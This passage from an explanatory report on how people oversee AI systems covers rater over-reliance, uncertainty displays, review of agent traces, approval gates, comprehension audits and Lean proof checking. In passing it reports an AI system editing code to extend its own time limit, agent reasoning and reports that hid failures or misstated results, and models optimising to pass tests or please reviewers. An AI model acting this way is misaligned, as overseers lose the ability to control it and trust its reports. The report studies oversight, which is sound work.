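The 91.3% figure probably overstates how much the quotations helped. The follow-up experiment was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

A later round supports this explanation. By then, raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. When the doubtful sentences went to a majority vote of these raters, overall accuracy was almost the same without help (90.3%) as with the quotations (90.5%). Individual raters who saw the entire output, including verdicts and confidence, were right less often on the 280 sentences (70.0%) than those who saw none of it (74.1%).

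Jain and colleagues attribute the change to the raters' greater skill. Practised raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotations would help them less. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were still right only 60.5% of the time, so raters had more accuracy to lose by following those verdicts as they improved. The experiment did not test either explanation directly, but it shows that a display chosen by testing beginners can become harmful even when the software stays the same.

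In one experiment, offering raters double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right did not significantly raise overall accuracy. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. Money had reduced over-reliance in the mazes, perhaps because anyone willing to follow the path could see the error. But someone checking a factual claim can work harder and still not find the evidence that settles it.

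### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people engage with the question before they can accept the AI's answer. These designs are called *cognitive forcing functions*, a term from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people. One required participants to give their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

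Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. The table covers the first part of the task, identifying the ingredient.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
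|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions still did much worse than people who hadn't. Overall accuracy barely changed and stayed well below the AI's own 75%. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right, which offset the gain on the questions it got wrong. On the complete task, including the replacement, the drop in over-reliance was not statistically significant. The experiment found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so it does not show that giving an answer first works better than a short wait.

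People found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs with AI, people tended to do best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing is therefore hard to sell in a commercial product, where a competitor can offer the answer immediately.

The benefits also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they said they enjoyed effortful thinking. In the upper half, forcing reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. With forcing, people in the lower half spotted the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong, but their accuracy on the complete task did not improve significantly.

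Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision greatly. That would reduce the annoyance, but it requires a way to predict which cases those are, as routing does.

### Showing uncertainty in chat answers

Even if routing can make good use of an AI's confidence, showing that confidence to users helps only those who could sometimes be more accurate by other means. On a question with two possible answers, a calibrated system is always at least 50% confident in the answer it chooses, so someone who knows nothing about the subject should accept that answer whether the screen shows 55% or 95%. Someone who is right about 70% of the time on such questions should defer at 95% and rely on their own judgement at 55%, but few people know their own accuracy this well.

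Confidence scores also cannot show which answers are wrong, since right and wrong answers can have the same score. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports an earlier finding that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but, for this reason, did not improve their decisions.

A single number also hides where in a long answer the doubt lies. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of which were wrong, and could also search the web. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of these forms:

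- a bar for the whole answer
- a diagram with a value for each step of the argument
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched the web less and used the provided links less. They appear to have used the diagram in place of outside evidence.

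The signals were probably weak. The shading was calculated from the probability the model gave to each word, which can be low when a true statement could be phrased in two ways and high for a false name. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the imperfect confidence values that existing methods produced, including overconfident ones. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of what a developer could build at the time, but it does not show how people would use a much better signal.

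People also disagree about what "confidence" means. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some of the eight people interviewed read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a system showing high confidence had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Confidence labels are meant to help people decide what to check, but this interpretation can lead them to skip checking.

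The same paper reports an experiment with 5,151 people, who saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with various confidence or source indicators, or with none. The indicators slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed at first, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

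Some of that is reasonable, since a confidence label tells you little about an answer you already know is wrong. But a chatbot that marks a wrong answer as doubtful gives a useful warning, and some interviewees had said they would appreciate it. The experiment found that these warnings did not lastingly improve people's impressions of the chatbot. It also measured only impressions, not decisions, so it can't show whether any indicator would have stopped people from acting on a wrong answer.

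In a small experiment, *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links the claims in an AI answer about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this display than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on it significantly less. A commercial service that adds citations or warnings should therefore measure what its users do with wrong answers, because a survey about trust would not show this.

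### What routing needs

Of the designs in these experiments, routing has the clearest evidence of improving on a system that is better than its reviewers. When people in the DeepMind experiment rated all the sentences, they were still less accurate than the AI, no matter how its help was displayed.

Routing works only if the AI's confidence is lower where it makes more errors. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure the gain. A threshold chosen this way may do less well on new material. The later round used new ratings but the same sentences, so it was only a partial test.

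Even with a good confidence threshold, nobody reviews the answers above it. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which 125 were on sentences above the threshold. If people had judged all 280 sentences below it perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. Agreement between repeated runs also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The other requirement is a set of cases where people are still better. This experiment used a 2024 model, and a current one would probably make fewer errors on these sentences. If it got more than 71.3% of the 280 right, the original raters' votes would no longer improve the result. The newer model would have its own doubtful cases, but there might be fewer, and people might find them just as difficult. Researchers would have to retest this for each new system, using answers they know to be correct.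 Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to obtain as AI approaches and passes the experts who supply them.

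## How can people review long tasks carried out by AI agents?

The raters in the DeepMind experiment judged one sentence at a time. An AI *agent* takes a goal, such as comparing ticket prices for a family, and works towards it in many steps by searching websites, running code or editing files. Most agents show a *trace*, a record of their plan, steps, sources and reasoning. Reading the trace is one way to check the result, but it can take longer than doing the task.

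### Why many steps are harder to check than one answer

An error in one step can spoil everything after it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error makes the result wrong. It then completes about 90% of 10-step tasks correctly, but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The error may also be hard to find. If one step in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of seeing it.

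Reading everything that agents write during a long task is slow. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh (2026) for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that was asked which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Someone with a list of birthplaces and a map might well answer the question sooner.

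Other errors come from assumptions the agent didn't make obvious. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times in a year.

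Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

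Finding an assumption doesn't always tell a reviewer whether the answer is right. The aquarium's daily prices varied, and the three participants who noticed this wanted to use different figures, such as the average, the highest or the weekend price. In such cases, the reviewer has to decide what the question meant as well as whether the agent answered it.

### Three shorter displays

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three ways to summarize it:

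- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows.
- The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, marked as met or not, and the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants could still open the full trace. They judged three results with each display, two of them wrong.

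| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan without the details of how the agent carried it out. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong number.

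People judged results most accurately with the specification, but they also took longest and went back to the full trace more often. The specification's lead is uncertain because the numbers are small. When the result was wrong, people judged it correctly 15 times out of 23 with the specification and nine times out of 23 with the flowchart. Each display was also used with different tasks, so those for the specification may have been easier.

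### Faster review with as many missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Readers could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it was unknown whether the agent had met it, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it.

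Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes for each result.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time spent when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
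| Time spent on any result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

When people caught an error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface. Dividing 41 by the standard deviation of their times, about 62 seconds, gives 0.66. A small correction for sample size makes the effect *g* = −0.65, where the minus sign means less time.

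Judging by the published figures, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because they rejected none of the right results, compared with two when using the ordinary trace. They did much better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting everything, but only because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong results.

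The experiment had too few participants to establish how large any of these effects is. The interval for accuracy ranges from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the interval for time on caught errors includes no effect. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 judgements with each interface, some of which may come from the same person. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, although fewer are needed when everyone tries both versions. Small studies are better at revealing that a problem exists, such as the missed assumptions in the aquarium task.

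The check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. A reviewer could see a green mark beside the error they were looking for. The AI's verdicts had similarly misled the DeepMind raters, but selected quotations had not. An interface that links each requirement to its evidence without marking it as met might work better, but the researchers did not test one.

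### Approvals and limits

A person can approve only the steps that would be hard to undo, such as making a payment or deleting files, instead of reviewing the whole trace. Magentic-UI works this way. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the agent would ask before taking "actions of consequence".

Restricting approval to such steps keeps the requests rare. People who see many requests stop paying attention, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue". But approval guards against only some kinds of harm. Estimating the price of a child's ticket is reversible, so it would never trigger a request. And a request to approve a payment won't help a buyer who hasn't noticed that the tickets are for the wrong day.

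Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useful only to someone who knows what the agent has done and when to stop it. They base this on observations of a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. They describe cases in detail but report no figures for how often each method of oversight succeeds.

People can also restrict an agent before it starts, for example by limiting which files it can open or how long it can run. The agent must not be able to change these limits. Sakana AI reported in 2024 that when experiments run by its "AI Scientist" took too long, the system tried to edit the code to allow itself more time.

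A written specification gives the reviewer something definite to check, but writing one takes work. The biologists debated how much of the method to include in their instructions. The agent had to fill in the gaps when instructions were sparse, but detailed instructions meant that a scientist had already done part of the thinking. In one small test, detailed instructions slightly improved the agent's performance but made it more expensive to run.

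No specification will cover everything, partly because people change their minds. Some participants in the first Microsoft study added requirements after seeing what the agent had found. One participant asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, received five of the six, and decided that was good enough.

### Watching the work or auditing it afterwards

Reviewers who watch an agent live can stop an error before it spreads, but they have to be looking at the right moment. Two people noticed the assumption about residency in the aquarium task. One happened to be watching when the agent made it, and the other had been prompted by the agent.

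A well-chosen signal can make an agent's work easier to monitor. In one of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to work out from video data when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn, which a biologist can check in seconds. But the graph doesn't reveal every error. An agent that moves data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which starts from one, can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

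This example shows what a useful signal might look like, but it doesn't test live monitoring, because the laboratory examines its agents' work after they finish rather than watching them continuously.

One such examination found an error that checking the answer had missed. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged the results across flies. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. A scientist who reused the method on other flies could easily get a wrong answer.

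An audit like this needs good records, and many developers don't publish them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A random seed is the starting number that lets a program repeat the same random choices. Without these records, an outsider can run the system again but may not be able to tell how it reached a published result.

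### The model's reasoning as evidence

A trace often includes reasoning the model wrote as it worked. This is easier to read than a list of commands, and it may reveal a guess that the final answer leaves out. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, and agents' reports concealed failures. Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation of its own behaviour a poor substitute for an audit.

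Even a simple statement in the trace can be wrong. In the first Microsoft study, one participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the trace, all three items were in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two of them.

The cart was the better evidence because the model had not written it. A reviewer can similarly compare the reasoning with the files the agent changed, the pages it opened, or a log of its commands kept by separate software. The reasoning is more useful when the model reports a problem, such as having guessed a price, because the reviewer then knows what to check. A reviewer learns much less when the model mentions no problem, because it may have left one out.

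The reliability of the reasoning may also change from one model to the next. If developers reward a model for reasoning that reviewers like, its reasoning could become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as the arguments did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Reviewing as a regular job

Most experiments on reviewing last an hour or two, but an employee may have to review every week. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on the assistant's behavior. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, making at least 40 in total. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the course.

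The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. Their doubt was reasonable, because their feedback changed the assistant's instructions only once in the three months. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. The tutors could verify the assistant's answers but had little power to correct its behaviour, which oversight also requires.

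They also lacked a shared standard. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and judging it the opposite way in another. An interface can make such disagreements visible, but somebody still has to decide how the assistant should behave.

In the ninth week, the researchers added six features. Tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. The filter made the work less monotonous, but the conversations people choose because they are interesting may not be typical. Tutors were still unsure what effect their feedback had.

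Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so the study can't show whether boredom made them less accurate. The tutors also used the new features for only about three weeks. Mitchell and colleagues raise a more serious long-term concern, that people who leave more of a task to a machine lose practice in the skills they need to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge first described this problem in 1983.

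### More code than people can read

Software teams have long had a colleague review a programmer's proposed change, known as a *pull request*, before it becomes part of the shared program. AI has greatly increased the amount of code that people can submit.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183%. For pull requests with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate. For pull requests with signs of AI use, comments fell to 36% of that rate.

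These figures suggest that people still review most changes but examine each line less closely. They may be doing more work in total. If the amount of code rises by 183% and comments per line fall by 54%, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different groups of contributors.

Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. Some of the additional code may be routine, and automated reviewers may now catch faults that people used to point out. The study could not detect all AI use, so some pull requests in the "no AI" group probably contain AI-written code.

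Large AI companies face the same pressure. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code its models write. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

### Testing what the developers understand

If people can't read everything an AI agent produces, an auditor can at least check whether they understand the important parts. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it in advance. The auditor then calls the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes.

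They have to explain how the work was designed, what the code does, and why they made the main decisions. They also need to be familiar with the results, but they don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does when nobody in the field could. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. At least one person must show adequate understanding of each important topic.

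The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A team that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. The proposal protects individual employees from punishment, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

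Auditors would examine only a sample. If they choose *n* pieces of work at random and a share *p* would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. A company with rare but serious gaps could therefore pass many audits in a row unless the auditors also look for warning signs, such as large changes that received little review.

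Some indirect evidence supports comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance left programmers with a poorer understanding of a software library new to them. They also cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But nobody has tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may also hesitate to fail it.

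Passing would show that someone could investigate when something goes wrong. It would not prove that the work is correct, since people can understand a program well and still overlook an error in it. Passing becomes harder as AI systems improve, and a team might eventually fail because no person can follow the work at all. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before then. They would continue to require human oversight until a developer can make a strong case that fully automated AI research is safe.

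## Which answers can come with a proof or test that anyone can run?

People can sometimes check an AI system's result even when its work is too long or too difficult to follow. To do this, they need a certificate, such as the path drawn through a maze or the factors of 8,051.

Proving that something is impossible may take a much longer proof than showing that it is possible. In 2016, the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, and a list of each number's colour proves it. It becomes impossible when 7,825 is included, and the proof of that filled about 200 terabytes. No person can read that much, but a computer can check it because every step follows a fixed rule.

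### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. A *formal proof* includes every step and is written in a language such as Lean, so a computer can check it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a theorem short enough to follow. It says that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. In Lean, the statement looks much the same: `(x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1`. The first bracket says that *x* is a real number, the second gives the condition, and the claim follows the last colon. A proof needs four steps:

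1. The expression equals (*x* − 1)² × (*x* + 1), as multiplying out confirms.
2. (*x* − 1)² is not negative, because no real number has a negative square.
3. *x* + 1 is not negative, because *x* is at least −1.
4. Two numbers that are not negative have a product that is not negative.

The author then compiles the file by running Lean on it. Even the first step breaks down into many smaller ones, such as replacing *a* × (*b* + *c*) with *a* × *b* + *a* × *c*. Helper programs called *tactics* usually find these smaller steps. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks each one against Lean's basic rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

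It therefore doesn't matter whether the author is a mathematician or an unreliable AI system, or whether a tactic has a bug. If the first step gave the factors as (*x* − 1) × (*x* + 1)², Lean would reject it, because that product is −1 when *x* is 0, while the original expression is 1. Users have to trust only the kernel and the computer it runs on, and they can repeat the check with a kernel someone else wrote.

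Twelve referees could not certify the original proof of the Kepler conjecture. Thomas Hales and colleagues settled the conjecture in 2014 by completing a formal proof, which a computer can check.

### What the checker leaves to people

A formal proof shows that the statement in the file follows from Lean's axioms and the file's definitions. Someone still has to check that this is the statement people meant. For example, if a file declares 2 and 3 as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Lean calculates 2 − 3 as 0. And if the theorem above mistakenly required *x* to be both greater than 1 and less than 0, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about *x*, because no number meets that condition.

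An author can also leave gaps in a Lean proof by writing the placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing or by adding axioms. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs, in a 249-page document. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of all 249 pages, list the axioms the proofs use, search for placeholders and run an independent kernel. Only checking the statements takes mathematical expertise, but it can take a lot, because a one-line statement may depend on pages of definitions.

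The kernel also can't check whether a result is new or worth knowing. OpenAI announced that there had been no progress on the main results for its ten problems in at least a decade. Within days, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

A formal proof does not certify the written explanation that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a written argument with the wrong factors and asked it to write the argument as a formal proof in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the right factors. A reader who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written argument would have accepted a false argument for a true theorem.

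### The Navier–Stokes proof

The same problem has come up with a far more important result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had shown that this can happen. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

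In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to The Rundown AI, two of the four accepted versions of the problem allow this, and OpenAI says it has proved both. People have to check whether the formal statement matches one of these versions, because the kernel does not. Two days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

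Bastounis and colleagues then compared the written paper with the Lean code and found differences. One estimate in the paper requires bounds on four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function. The corresponding Lean results require bounds on five, a stronger assumption, so they prove less. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers say that the Lean code does not show the written proof to be right, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

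If an AI system translating a paper's proof into Lean only has to produce something that Lean accepts, it can keep changing the proof until it passes, and nothing checks whether the result still follows the paper. A flaw in the paper's proof makes a departure from it more likely, because Lean would reject a faithful translation.

About two months after the announcement, Hansen believed that the Lean code did reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem has good support, but the paper that mathematicians are trying to learn from still needs ordinary review.

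Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve for every case. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but experts can still compare one paper with its Lean code. The researchers did so here with help from AI, and describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

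### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased model in a public repository. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

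According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. A company representative told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that about half of the results were released without full verification. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that the unformalized results may contain errors.

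OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation among the changes. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

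The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because nobody had yet checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

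The number of failures affects how far to trust an unformalized proof. Suppose the model can solve 350 of 4,000 problems, and for 1% of the others it writes a wrong proof that looks right. That adds about 36 wrong proofs, so roughly 9% of its apparent solutions are wrong. If it had attempted only 400 problems, including the same 350, there would probably be at most one wrong proof. Formal proofs avoid this problem because Lean checks each one separately, however many attempts failed.

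Some critics objected more to how OpenAI released the work than to the errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have published the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

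Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an experienced mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The article points out that mathematicians have traditionally settled what is true by consensus. A formal proof can replace part of that process, but it doesn't help mathematicians understand why a theorem holds or use its ideas elsewhere.

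OpenAI has answered some of these objections. It records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, and it has promised more Lean proofs, better explanations and citations in future releases, and money for workshops on the results. Some mathematicians were also enthusiastic, including Michael Douglas of Harvard University, who said the release began a new era. But people outside the company still have to do most of the immediate work of checking the results that have no formal proof.

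### What the mathematicians' advisory group asked for

OpenAI had taken advice before the release. It had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. One member, Hairer, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that the members have signed nothing limiting what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

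AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release mathematical results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, starts from a long-standing norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. Since companies are doing so anyway, it also recommends how they should release the results. According to Infobae, one recommendation is to be more open about the model used.

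OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and, for ten of the families, summaries of the model's reasoning. But it used a model that outsiders could not use, which the group had asked companies not to do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not name the model or publish its prompts, and that the group has not endorsed the findings. It is also hard to see how "raw research data" could meet the norm that authors understand their papers and have verified them.

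On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of another million-dollar problem. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. The delay may prevent another public correction, but outsiders can't check the proof until it is released.

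Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss the future of their field. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts guide the construction of shared formal libraries. Such libraries would help ensure that a formal proof proves the intended statement, because a definition that many people have used and examined is less likely to contain an unnoticed mistake than one an AI system wrote for a single proof.

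### Tests, specifications and other partial certificates

Few answers outside mathematics can come with a complete proof, but many can come with evidence that covers part of the claim.

Software *tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Anyone can run them, but they cover only those inputs. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 100 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Training a model to pass particular tests also makes them weaker evidence, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment with programs. The tests may also be wrong and reject a correct program.

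A *formal specification* defines what a program must do for every input, and a proof can then show that the program does it. The specification has to include every requirement that matters. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. It must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input.

Proofs about real software also depend on assumptions. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and assumed that the compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions), the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Such proofs can still prevent many errors. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with millions of random programs. They found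 errors in every compiler, but none in the proved parts of CompCert, most of which its developers had proved correct.

When an answer quotes its sources, a computer can confirm that the words appear in the cited document. This catches invented quotations, but it doesn't show that the source is right or that the quotation is representative. For example, an answer could accurately quote a study's finding that a drug halved the risk of a disease, but omit the next sentence, where the reader would learn that the risk fell from two people in 10,000 to one. Even if every quotation is accurate, the system may have left out something important.

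*Reproducible calculations* come with the data and code that produced them. Running the code again can reveal an invented number, but it also repeats any mistake in the method, such as the agent's use of one fruit fly to represent a whole group. Using a different method is a better check, and sometimes takes much less computation. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check the product with random numbers. Each round takes about three million multiplications and misses a wrong product at most half the time, so 20 rounds miss it less than once in a million. Somebody still has to check that the tables contained the right data.

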